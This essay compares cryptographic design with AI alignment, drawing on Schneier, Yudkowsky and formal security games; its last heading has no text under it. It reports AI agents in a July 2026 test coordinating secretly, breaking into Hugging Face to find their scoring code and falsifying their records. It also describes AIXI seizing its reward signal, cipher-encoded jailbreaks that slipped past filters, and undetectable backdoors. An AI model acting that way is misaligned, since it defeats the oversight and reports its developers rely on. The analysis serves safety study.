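# Cryptographic design against intelligent adversaries as a model for AI alignment

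## What ciphers and AI alignment are each meant to secure

Cryptography is the design of methods that protect information from people trying to read, alter or forge it. AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Since the 2010s, some alignment researchers have proposed cryptography as a model for their own field, mainly because cryptographers assume that a clever opponent will look for any case the designer forgot. Judging whether the model is a good one requires knowing how cryptographers come to trust a design.

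### Ciphers, keys and signatures

A cipher turns a readable message into an unreadable one and back. The method can be public, but the users keep the key secret. The key is a string of bits that determines how the cipher scrambles the message. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), compares a key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe is useless against a thief who knows the combination.

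Shared-key encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. AES, the standard cipher of this kind, takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Two people who have never met must first agree on a key without an eavesdropper learning it, which is difficult. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of related keys. The owner publishes one, which anybody can use to encrypt, and keeps the other private for decrypting. Nobody should be able to work out the private key from the public one in any reasonable time. In RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who recovered the two primes could compute the private key. Public-key methods are slow, so most systems use them only to set up a shared key and then encrypt the data with a shared-key cipher such as AES.

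A digital signature also uses a key pair. The owner signs with the private key, and anybody can check the result with the public key, which tells them who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. Ordinary error-checking codes can't do this. As NIST points out, they catch accidental changes, such as noise on a line, but nobody can rely on them against deliberate ones. (Someone who alters the message can usually just recompute the code.)

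Signature schemes generally sign a short fingerprint of the message, computed by a hash function, which takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed length. Two different inputs with the same output are called a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. *Hash Functions*, a teaching text, gives the example of SHA-1, whose outputs have 160 bits, so even among 256-bit inputs there must be an enormous number of colliding pairs. (On average, 2^96 such inputs share each output.) Signatures are secure only if nobody can find a colliding pair. Otherwise, a forger could prepare a harmless contract and a ruinous one with the same hash, get the harmless one signed, and attach the signature to the other.

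### Counting security in bits

Cryptographers measure a design's security level by the amount of work the best known attack requires. A level of 128 bits means about 2^128 operations, or 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key, and each additional bit doubles the time.

The figure can differ from the length of the key. NIST rates AES with a 128-bit key at 128 bits of security, but RSA needs a 3,072-bit key to reach the same level, because there are much faster ways to factor a number than trying every possible divisor. The figure describes the best known attack, so it can drop suddenly when someone finds a better one, even if the cipher hasn't changed. NIST has also become wary of using one number for everything. Its December 2025 draft cites progress in factoring and related attacks, along with the prospect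 of quantum computers, and instead sorts the newer quantum-resistant schemes into categories by comparison. One category, for example, is for schemes that are at least as hard to break as it is to find an AES-128 key.

Hash functions are also limited by the birthday bound. An attacker needs about 2^n tries to find an input that matches a given n-bit hash, but far fewer to find any two inputs whose hashes match. Similarly, a room of only 23 people has a slightly better than even chance of containing a shared birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs. An attacker who computes k hashes gets roughly k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^n. At k = 2^(n/2), the expected number of matches is one half, which gives about a 39 percent chance of at least one collision. Computing about 18 percent more hashes raises the chance to 50 percent. A hash function's security against collisions,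 measured in bits, is therefore at most half its output length, the rule that NIST's *Hash Functions* page applies.

Finding a collision therefore takes about 2^64 tries for MD5, which has 128-bit outputs, and about 2^80 for SHA-1, which has 160-bit outputs. The imaginary machine above would need 18 seconds for MD5 and two weeks for SHA-1.

This attack works on every hash function, so the birthday bound is an upper limit on collision resistance, and flaws in a particular design can only make its actual resistance lower. The summary of MD5's specification reprinted in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia gives 2^64 operations as the conjectured difficulty of finding a collision, and adds that the algorithm is relatively new and that further analysis is justified. Researchers later found collisions in both MD5 and SHA-1 with much less work than the birthday bound, and NIST now rates SHA-1's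 collision resistance below 80 bits.

### What alignment asks for

Nobody has a figure like that for an AI system. Developers first train a large language model to predict text well by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers. They then train it further towards the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's outputs, and training adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the ones they liked more likely. Developers also reward models for succeeding at tasks that a program can score, such as coding problems.

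What RLHF does inside the model is mostly unknown. Scott Alexander wrote on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2026, "Nobody knows, in detail, how RLHF works." He compares it to parents punishing a child for stealing cookies. The child may learn a moral rule, come to fear punishment, or resolve not to get caught next time. The child would behave the same way in front of the parents in all three cases, but alignment, as defined above, concerns behavior when the parents are absent.

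A cipher has to keep a message secret from an outsider who lacks the key, whereas alignment has to keep a system's own behavior within intentions that nobody has fully written down.

### How the comparison came about

The idea passed from security to AI alignment through the phrase "security mindset". In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Bruce Schneier describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to fill in with an address so that the company could mail the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone the customer named. Schneier writes that good engineers think about how things can be made to work, while security people think about how things can be made to fail, and that most designers never learn to think about failure in this way.

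The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to work on the safety of advanced AI, took this up. MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* says that people who propose safe AI designs tend to ask how a solution will work and rarely how it will fail. One such proposal was an AI that only makes predictions and gives text answers, choosing whichever answer it predicts will achieve the user's stated goal. Viliam Bur found a way this could fail. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI answers that the user will inevitably die soon. The user despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The AI could produce this answer just by searching for answers that score well, without any ill will.

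Yudkowsky's page *AI safety mindset*, last updated in August 2017, makes the comparison with cryptography explicit. Yudkowsky writes that the strain of designing a smarter-than-human AI that does not become adversarial is "similar in many respects to the strain from cryptography facing an intelligent adversary". The central example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the programmers would steer the agent by controlling that signal. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. In doing so, AIXI would be following its formula, which ranks actions only by reward.

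A bridge engineer needs to find one design that stands up, but a cryptographer needs a design against which *every* attack within the opponent's reach fails, and no number of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail too. Yudkowsky argues that alignment resembles cipher design in this respect, because anyone who expects a powerful optimiser to produce a certain result is implicitly claiming that no other possible result would score higher. This is the most useful part of the comparison, and it does not depend on imagining the AI as an enemy. Yudkowsky grants that the AI should not be an adversary at all if everything goes right, though he calls that a large "if".

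In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, from November 2017, Coral, a computer security professional, asks Amber, a philanthropist, to imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Random inputs, even a billion a second, will not hit one of these before the end of the universe, but an opponent who understands the program may find one deliberately. Coral says the trouble is optimisation, some systematic force that selects for the strange cases, whether or not there is a person behind it. She is correcting Amber's conclusion that the trouble is an adversary who may be cleverer than the programmer.

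The title contrasts ordinary paranoia, the habit of imagining attacks and blocking each one, with security mindset, the habit of removing the assumptions that a system's safety depends on. Amber wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the encryption key elsewhere on the disk. Coral asks why she shouldn't hide seven keys in seven places. That would add little protection, because an intruder who can read the disk directly can probably read all seven. A better system stores only a hash of each password and compares it with the hash of whatever a user types, so a thief who reads the whole file still has no password to type in.

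Yudkowsky applies the lesson to AI with an exchange about a system that might improve itself overnight, while nobody is watching. The other person thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that safety shouldn't depend on that guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it. This removes one assumption but adds another, that the system can measure its own improvement correctly, and Yudkowsky allows that the design might still fail through some other mistake. The proposal is at best a sketch of a technique, unlike password hashing, which is finished and has been used for decades.

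### Trial and error, or right the first time

The comparison matters because people disagree about whether alignment can be improved by trial and error or must be right the first time it counts. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, argues for trial and error. Decker objects to *AI 2040*, which proposes pausing AI development at a high level of capability and using the AI to research alignment before going further. Decker doubts that such research would find anything deep without contact with the systems in question, and expects AI to follow the pattern of aviation, where no grand theory explains why aircraft crash. When an engine fails from metal fatigue, regulators mandate inspections. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for deviations.

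Alexander answers with a story about Decker, who falls into Hell and becomes the slave of slow-witted demons. They beat him for every error and every escape attempt until he stops making either. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him and give the copies superhuman strength. They plan to keep control as they always have, by beating any copy that misbehaves. Alexander's point is that corrections that work on a weaker party may have taught it only to wait until it is strong enough to resist.

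Alexander's evidence that this is more than a story comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on 898 hacking problems in tens of thousands of separate runs that were not supposed to interact. About 1,200 of the agents set up a shared message board, and several hundred helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the code that scored their work. Some had falsified their own records. At least one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been through alignment training.

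That is hard to fit into the aviation analogy, in which faults are independent and don't conceal themselves. But Alexander concedes in a footnote that misbehaviour models learn from scored tasks doesn't seem to spread immediately to other settings, and that AI companies seem set on fixing the specific cause. Decker could fairly add that the break-in was survivable and that investigators learned a great deal from it. The two sides disagree most about whether current failures resemble those that more capable systems would later produce, and whether anyone would get a second try after those later failures.

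Cryptography offers support for both sides. MD5 and SHA-1 were widely used, then broken and replaced, and NIST still periodically reassesses its approved algorithms and revises or withdraws standards that prove inadequate, which looks like Decker's method. But NIST also requires intensive analysis before it approves an algorithm, and cryptographers have designed replacements for RSA ahead of the quantum computers that would defeat it. MIRI (2014) cites this post-quantum work as a precedent for studying AI safety early. It also cites research on covert channels, hidden routes by which a system can leak information, which began decades before anyone observed one in practice.

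Cryptographers do learn by trial and error, then, but they try to have most of the errors before anybody depends on the design, at the hands of colleagues who publish the attack. Alignment researchers would need something similar: a way to break their methods early and cheaply, and some reason to think that those breaks resemble the ones that would occur in use. They also start with less to go on. In the follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber asks about a system so new that its builders must invent their own best practices, and Coral calls that "serious business". Cryptography has had time to settle on its practices, and a new cipher usually earns trust in roughly this order:

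1. The designers state what would count as a break, and what the attacker can see, ask for and compute.
2. They publish the whole design and keep only the keys secret.
3. They keep it simple enough for outsiders to analyse.
4. They prove what they can, often that breaking the scheme would mean solving a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard.
5. Other cryptographers attack it, for years.
6. Its users track how close the best attacks have come, and replace it before one becomes affordable.

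## Defining what counts as a break

Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, held that people must define security rigorously before they can discuss whether a system has it. Otherwise, if someone shows that a cipher reveals whether two encrypted messages are identical, the designer can reply that it was never meant to hide this. Nobody can settle the argument unless the designer stated beforehand what the cipher had to hide, and from whom.

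In the early days of modern cryptography, designers had no rigorous way to define a break. They offered informal arguments for a scheme's security, and people considered it secure until somebody found an attack (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*). Goldwasser and Micali (1982) set a much stricter standard in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*. An attacker who knows the encryption method and sees the encrypted message should learn nothing about its contents. A cipher that conceals the exact salary in a payroll file would still fail if it revealed whether the salary is above $100,000. The journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984), limited the attacker's computing power, since anyone with unlimited time could try every possible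 private key.

### The guessing game

"Nothing at all" sounds hard to test, but cryptographers turned it into a game between an attacker and a referee. For public-key encryption, it goes like this:

1. The referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker submits two messages of the same length.
3. The referee flips a coin to choose one of the two, encrypts it, and hands over the result.
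4. The attacker computes for as long as the rules allow, then guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the probability of a correct guess minus one half. (Some textbooks double it so that it runs from 0 to 1.) A scheme passes if every attacker within the computing limit has a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows.

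Because the attacker picks the messages, the designer doesn't have to list every possible leak. If a cipher revealed whether a salary was above $100,000, the attacker would submit $90,000 and $110,000, padded to the same length, and identify which one was encrypted every time. The definition requires messages of equal length because most ciphers do not hide length.

The game also rules out some natural designs, such as basic RSA. Basic RSA always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext, so the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext they were given. Any scheme that passes must use fresh randomness in each encryption, which is why both of Goldwasser and Micali's titles include the word "probabilistic".

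Even a small advantage matters. An attacker who is right 51 percent of the time has an advantage of only 0.01. But if a system encrypts the same message 10,000 times with fresh randomness, and the attacker's guesses are independent, a majority vote of those guesses will be right about 98 percent of the time.

Signatures use a different game, in which the attacker gets the public key and can ask the owner to sign any messages, as many as time allows. To win, the attacker must produce a valid signature on a message the owner never signed. Guessing almost never works, so the advantage is just the probability of winning. The forger with two colliding contracts wins this game because the owner never signed the ruinous one.

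Neither game tests whether the scheme is useful. A cipher that turned every message into a row of zeros would give the attacker no advantage, but nobody could decrypt the result. Cryptographers therefore also require correctness, meaning that the scheme works when nobody attacks it.

### The biclique attack on AES

AES encrypts blocks of 128 bits. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021), written for NIST, cites the original call for submissions, which listed among its criteria how far a candidate's output was "indistinguishable from a random permutation". This describes another guessing game, in which the attacker submits blocks, gets back either their AES encryptions under a secret key or the results of a random shuffling of all possible blocks, and has to guess which. Anyone who finds the key wins easily, so cryptographers compare every attack with the crudest one, trying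 all 2^128 keys.

*Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, August 2011) presented the first attack to find a key of the full AES-128 faster than trying every possible key. It takes about 2^126.1 operations. The attack extends the older meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker computes forward from the original block and backward from the encrypted one, and looks for keys that make the two calculations agree in the middle. The attacker first divides the possible keys into square grids with 2^d rows and 2^d columns. For each grid, the attacker builds a biclique, a set of 2^d internal states and 2^d encrypted blocks in which each key of the grid connects one state to one block. The attacker does about 2 × 2^d calculations in full and stores them, then redoes only the parts that differ for each of the 2^(2d) keys in the grid.

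The attacker still goes through every key, but with a little over a quarter of the usual computation. The imaginary machine that needed ten trillion years for AES-128 would now need about three trillion. The attacker would also need the key's owner to decrypt 2^88 blocks of the attacker's choosing, and transferring those at a terabyte a second would take more than 150 million years. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that the attack did not threaten the practical use of AES in any way, and on the title slide of their talk they suggested renaming the cipher AES-126.

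The Register (2011) called AES "broken" in a headline and received many complaints. It then explained that cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack on it is faster than trying every key. The headline was right by that standard, but the break was theoretical and changed nothing in practice. When NIST later updated the AES standard, it made no technical changes to the algorithm.

Even this strict definition left room for disagreement. Mouha counts the biclique attack as a weakness because it does not work on every cipher with the same key and block size. But the attack still searches through all the keys, skipping some of the ten rounds AES uses to scramble each block. Mouha argues that if an "operation" means one elementary step instead of one full encryption, the attack does not lower the security level. The disagreement is over a factor of less than four in a 39-digit number, and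 it clearly depends on how an operation is defined.

The rules also determine which attacks count. Mouha lists an attack on the full AES-256 that takes about 2^99.5 operations, far fewer than 2^256. This attack belongs to a different game, in which the attacker sees encryptions under several secret keys and knows the mathematical relationship between them. Systems can avoid the attack by generating every key at random.

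### Checking a claimed break

With the rules fixed, anyone can check a claimed break. If the attack takes little computation, they can play the game and count the wins. If it takes too much to run, they can check its parts. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a new attack on AES-128 shortened from ten rounds to seven. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a walkthrough of the work, explains that Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini used an AI model to find it. The attack cuts the work from about 2^99 operations to about 2^90, but it needs 2^105 chosen blocks, which is too many to run it in practice. Nasr and Carlini ran the whole attack on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key. On seven-round AES, they skipped the two steps that were too large, supplied the results those steps should give, and recovered all 50 planted keys. A proof checker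 confirmed the central equation.

This kind of checking requires the attackers to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or release their methods, so the public can't tell which game an attacker would now win, or by how much.

A definition also keeps both sides from changing the standard afterward. The designers of AES could not answer the biclique attack by saying they had only ever intended 126 bits of security, and Nasr and Carlini could not present an attack on seven rounds as a break of the full cipher. The drawback is that many attacks that count as breaks are harmless. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, stresses that a publishable result, even a bombshell, can be far from one that breaks real traffic.

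### A game for dangerous instructions

A simple game can serve as a first attempt at defining the claim that a language model never gives dangerous instructions. The developer trains the model, the attacker sends it any prompts, and the attacker wins if a reply contains dangerous instructions. A model that refused every request would never lose this game, so, as with ciphers, a second requirement has to exclude useless designs.

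Deciding who won is harder here than in the encryption game, where the referee compares the guess with the coin, because somebody has to read the reply and decide whether it is dangerous. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini complained to alignment researchers about not knowing how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Researchers often use a substitute, such as how likely the model is to begin its reply with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". But a model can begin like that and continue with nonsense, or give real instructions without the phrase. Carlini feared that researchers would publish defences without formally stating what they had achieved, and that nobody would be able to check them.

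Goldwasser met a similar obstacle when she first wanted to apply cryptographic tools to alignment itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she did not know what aligning a model with human values meant, "since human values seem to be a moving target". Cryptographers write definitions to avoid this problem.

More fundamentally, the referee's job is hard to automate because a fast program that could recognise every dangerous reply would already solve the developer's problem. The developer could run it as a filter and block whatever it flagged. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the judge of harmfulness as an oracle, a black box that neither the model nor the filter can consult. In practice, a filter must decide in moments, whereas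 a panel of chemists acting as referee could spend a week on one reply. The panel would probably agree about a complete, working recipe, but it would be less likely to agree about a recipe with one step missing, or about ten innocent answers that add up to a recipe.

The game must also cover every prompt an attacker could write, including ones no tester has thought of. Quanta Magazine describes how Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues hid forbidden requests in a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another. The filters on several commercial models could not decode the requests and let them through, but the models themselves decoded and answered them. The encryption game also covers every possible pair of messages, but cryptographers can sometimes prove a result for all of them at once by a reduction to a hard mathematical problem. Nobody has such a proof for a language model, so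 developers test a sample of prompts and hope that the rest are similar.

Then someone has to choose an acceptable failure rate. Villa and colleagues point out that an attack which succeeds with probability p needs about 1/p attempts. An attacker with a script would soon break a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts. Testing can't establish very low failure rates. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in a billion prompts, a developer would need about three billion trials without a single failure. Even then, the result would apply only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, and an attacker chooses prompts differently.

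### A game for hidden goals

The guessing game itself looks promising for the claim that a model does not pursue hidden goals. The referee flips a coin to decide whether to train an ordinary model or one with a secret goal. An auditor examines the model and guesses which it is. The auditor is on the defender's side, so a large advantage over random guessing is desirable here.

The referee in this game can reliably score the auditor's guess because the referee knows whether a hidden goal was planted. But the developer wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal when nobody planted one, and in that case nobody can score the guess. An auditor's record with planted goals is useful evidence only if goals that arise by accident in training look similar from the outside, which the game cannot establish. It is also unclear what counts as a goal. A model that flatters users because people rated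 flattering answers more highly might have a hidden goal or just a learned habit.

The auditor can miss something even when someone did plant it. Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir found that a backdoor, a concealed behaviour that a secret input sets off, can be completely undetectable, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. SoS-VO's summary compares the guarantee that the backdoor is invisible to the guarantee offered by the strongest encryption, although the proofs concentrate on relatively simple models. A backdoor is not a goal, and an expert deliberately hid these backdoors, so the result doesn't show how often training hides anything by accident. It does mean that nobody should expect an efficient audit to work on every possible model.

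Choosing which situations to test is harder for hidden goals than for dangerous instructions. A tester can type in a dangerous request, but a model with a hidden goal might act on it only when it has real power and nobody is checking, and during a test somebody is always checking. A developer can also count how often a chatbot gives in to dangerous requests and then improve it, but if a powerful system acted on a hidden goal even once, there might be no chance to correct it.

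### Cryptographic games for AI agents

The most direct attempt to apply these games to AI is the March 2026 paper by Villa and colleagues, who include cryptographers and security researchers. They focus mainly on AI agents, which take actions such as reading email or running code for a user. They divide any AI system into two phases, one that learns a model from data and one that uses the model to answer a prompt. A predicate, φ, takes the prompt, its context and the result, and returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless.

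They then define two games. In the completeness game, which corresponds to correctness for ciphers, nobody tampers with the system, and the result must satisfy φ with probability at least p. In the security game, a list of permissions determines whether the attacker can inspect the model, query it, alter its training data or insert text into its context. The attacker wins by producing a result that violates φ. Trivial wins, such as training a model on the claim that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can, don't count.

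The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus 1 − p, the rate at which the system may fail anyway. If a system fails on 10 percent of prompts without an attacker and 15 percent with one, the advantage is 0.05. A system that fails half the time either way gives an advantage of zero, so the figure means little unless p is close to 1.

One result from this formalism concerns a strict definition of privacy, in which the attacker supplies all but one item of the training data and two candidates for the last, then guesses which candidate the developer used. Villa and colleagues prove that if no attacker has an advantage above ε, a model trained on n labelled pictures can tell cats from dogs with probability at most ½ + nε. With the negligible ε that cryptographers prefer, the model can do barely better than chance. But for a million pictures, the bound no longer limits accuracy once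 ε reaches one in two million, so the theorem leaves open whether useful models can offer weaker privacy protection. Cryptographic secrecy for every training item is too strict a requirement for a useful model, and Villa and colleagues conclude that only some of the data needs protecting.

The largest gap in Villa and colleagues' games is φ, which judges the outcome. The rules are exact, but they say φ is "not implementable" and that developers, users and governments may each want a different one. They also leave out attackers with partial knowledge of a model's internals. They define security as protection against malicious actors other than the model itself, so a model with a hidden goal doesn't count as an adversary.

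Narrower claims allow an objective check for breaks. Villa and colleagues review Progent, a system in which people write rules about which tools an agent may call and with what inputs, and a program blocks every other call. A break is a forbidden call that went through, and anyone with the logs can check for one. The guarantee depends on the rules, which people can get wrong, and it does not cover what the agent tells its user.

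## Publishing the design instead of trusting a homegrown one

Cryptographers publish their designs because outsiders need to know how a design works to look for a break. The argument for publishing, even though it seems to help attackers, combines an old rule about secrets with an observation about designers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". In the modern form given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

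Any secret can leak, so a system should have few of them, and they should be easy to replace. An army can replace a leaked key the same day, but if the leaked secret is a method built into all its machines, it needs new machines.

The principle doesn't require anyone to publish. A designer could assume that the enemy knows the whole design and still keep it unpublished. But Kerckhoffs did want people to publish attacks. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* describes how he broke the classical ciphers one after another. He denied that this made him a bad citizen, and argued that officers would keep endangering good ciphers through their blunders until they learned to decrypt.

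### Schneier's law

A design should be published because its author is badly placed to judge it. Schneier (1998) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that they can't break themselves. The writer Cory Doctorow later named this Schneier's law, although Charles Babbage had noticed much the same thing in 1864. Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law* that the mistake is to treat your own failure to break a cipher as evidence that nobody can.

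A designer's failure to break their own cipher is only very weak evidence that it is secure. Designers fix the flaws they notice as they work, so any that remain are ones they were unable to see. Suppose, for illustration, that one amateur cipher in 100 is secure, and that designers would spot the problem in only 5 percent of the weak ones. When a designer tries to break the finished cipher and fails, the chance that it is secure rises from 1 percent to 1.05 percent. If a skilled team that catches 95 percent of weak ciphers had tried and failed instead, the chance would be about 17 percent, which is still too low to rely on.

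### Two homemade ciphers

Yudkowsky's example of a homegrown cipher is one that untrained programmers keep reinventing. It uses XOR, which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. The programmer picks a secret word, repeats it beneath the message, and XORs each character with the one below it. XORing the result with the same repeated word restores the message.

Computers store each character as a number of eight bits. P is 01010000 and L is 01001100, so P XOR L is 00011100, or 28. With the key LOCK, the message PAY ANN PAY BOB becomes:

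| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | P A Y (space) | A N N (space) | P A Y (space) | B O B |
| Key | L O C K | L O C K | L O C K | L O C |
| Result | 28 14 26 107 | 13 1 13 107 | 28 14 26 107 | 14 0 1 |

An eavesdropper who sees only the bottom row, without the divisions, can still find the key. The sequence 28, 14, 26, 107 appears twice, eight places apart, because the same word was encrypted with the same part of the key. The key's length is therefore probably eight or a divisor of eight, and the 107 in every fourth place suggests four. Spaces are the most common character in English text, so the eavesdropper guesses that 107 is an encrypted space. A space is number 32, and 107 XOR 32 is 75, the number for K. If the eavesdropper then guesses that a message about money begins with PAY, the same calculation gives L, O and C, and the complete key decrypts the rest.

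A longer key helps less than the programmer would expect, because this attack only needs a message long enough for the key to repeat many times. There are about 10^141 keys of 100 letters, far more than AES has, but the attack doesn't search through them. Yudkowsky thinks the programmer imagined an adversary who looks at some random-seeming bits and gives up.

Better programmers make a subtler version of the mistake. Zimmermann (1991), in *Beware of Snake Oil*, recalls a cipher he devised at college in the early 1970s, long before he wrote the encryption program PGP. He added a stream of pseudorandom numbers to the message and believed that even intelligence agencies could not read the result. Years later he found the same scheme in several introductory texts, one of which assigned breaking it as simple homework. Ordinary pseudorandom generators are predictable, even though their output doesn't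 repeat every four letters. Someone who guesses part of the message can subtract it from the encrypted text, recover that part of the stream, and often calculate the rest.

Zimmermann also explains that customers don't catch these mistakes because the output of a weak cipher looks just as good as the output of a strong one, whereas people can tell when a spreadsheet program gives wrong answers.

A week of expert review doesn't make a homegrown design trustworthy either. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's firm broke the first version in a day and the second in two days, then broke the third as well, with the client fixing the algorithm after each break. The fourth version survived the 40 hours that the contract paid for, and the client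 went away happy. Schneier thought he was in some ways worse off than before, because he now had an algorithm with no obvious flaws and a written analysis to show buyers, but no good reason to trust the algorithm.

### Three secret ciphers

Companies and standards bodies have made the same mistake on a much larger scale.

The film industry designed the Content Scrambling System in secret to stop people copying DVDs. Each disc carried its own key, encrypted under 409 different player keys, so anyone who extracted one player key could open every disc. After somebody posted the algorithm anonymously in 1999, *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) showed that an attacker didn't need a player key. The disc's key had only 40 bits, and the cipher was so weak that finding the key took about 2^25 steps instead of 2^40, or under 18 seconds on an ordinary PC. Free programs for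 copying films soon circulated.

Publishing the cipher in advance would have exposed these flaws, but even a better cipher could not have made the scheme secure. Schneier (1999) pointed out in *DVD Encryption Broken* that a computer that plays a film must hold both the key and the decrypted film, where its owner can get at them.

The MIFARE Classic chip, used in London's Oyster card, its Dutch equivalent and many office passes, relied on a secret cipher with a 48-bit key. Two researchers recovered part of the cipher by slicing up a chip and photographing it under a microscope. Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues worked out the rest from the radio messages between cards and readers, using a device that cost about €40 to build (*Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, 2008). They could then recover a key in less than a second after one or two exchanges with a genuine reader. With the keys, an attacker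 could clone a card or restore it to an earlier state, such as its balance before a journey.

About 200 million of these cards were in use, some 85 percent of the contactless market. Seven years after the flaw was published, Meijer and Verdult (2015), in *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards*, still called the Mifare Classic the most widely deployed contactless smartcard in the world.

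**Police and industrial radio (2023).** TETRA is a European radio standard for police, emergency services, and operators of railways, pipelines and power grids. Most of the standard is public, but manufacturers had to sign non-disclosure agreements to see its ciphers. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes how the ciphers were extracted from a Motorola radio after more than two decades of secrecy. One of them, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before using it. A single graphics card tried every 32-bit value in about 52 seconds. At that speed, trying every 80-bit key would take over 400 million years.

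Meijer and colleagues call the weakening obviously deliberate, which makes this a different kind of failure from the homemade XOR cipher. TEA1's designers presumably knew what it did, but its users had no way to find out because the compression step was secret. The secrecy worked best against those users, since others probably knew about the weakness. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked 2006 diplomatic cable about exporting TETRA equipment to Iran, which put the encryption at "less than 40-bits". Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had also obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not plan to publish it.

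Secrecy also protected flaws that anyone could have found in the public part of the standard. TETRA's ciphers, like Zimmermann's, combine the message with a stream of key-dependent numbers, which is safe only if no stretch of the stream is ever used twice. The radios set their place in the stream from a time signal that the network broadcasts without proof of origin, so an attacker can broadcast a false time and make a radio reuse an old stretch. Meijer and colleagues suspect that nobody worked this out because the closed ciphers discouraged researchers from looking at TETRA at all.

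Cases like these can't show how often secret designs fail, because a secret cipher that holds up doesn't make the news. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2, the secret TETRA cipher for European emergency services. An organisation with enough expert codebreakers could in principle test a design thoroughly without publishing it. But outsiders would have to take its word for that, just as they had no way to tell that TEA2 was stronger than TEA1 while both were secret.

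### What the norm costs

Someone has to design ciphers, so cryptographers direct the advice never to design one at people who are choosing a cipher for a product, and set inventors a harder task. In a 1998 memo, Schneier told would-be designers to start by breaking other people's ciphers and publishing the results. He credited the strength of Twofish, a cipher he helped design, to more than 1,000 hours of analysis, much of it spent breaking simplified versions. The NSA cryptographer Brian Snow told Zimmermann that he would never trust an algorithm from someone who had not first spent a lot of time cracking codes.

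This makes the field hard to enter. Schneier was seeing about two new amateur ciphers a week, and he warned their designers that a cipher posted online by an unknown wouldn't get a second glance. Good designs may be lost this way. Publishing a design makes analysis possible but doesn't guarantee it, because someone with the necessary skill still has to think it worth their time.

The greater drawback of a shared standard is that it fails for everyone at once. Schneier rejected the objection that relying on one puts all one's eggs in one basket. He argued that a system is only as secure as its weakest component, and that no company can match the hundreds of thousands of hours of analysis behind a public standard. That is convincing advice for one company, but society as a whole is still exposed to a flaw in the shared standard. This is why the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced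 in December 2026 mattered to governments. If every company had used its own cipher, no single discovery could have affected so many users, though most of those ciphers would probably have been broken already.

### "Show me what you've broken"

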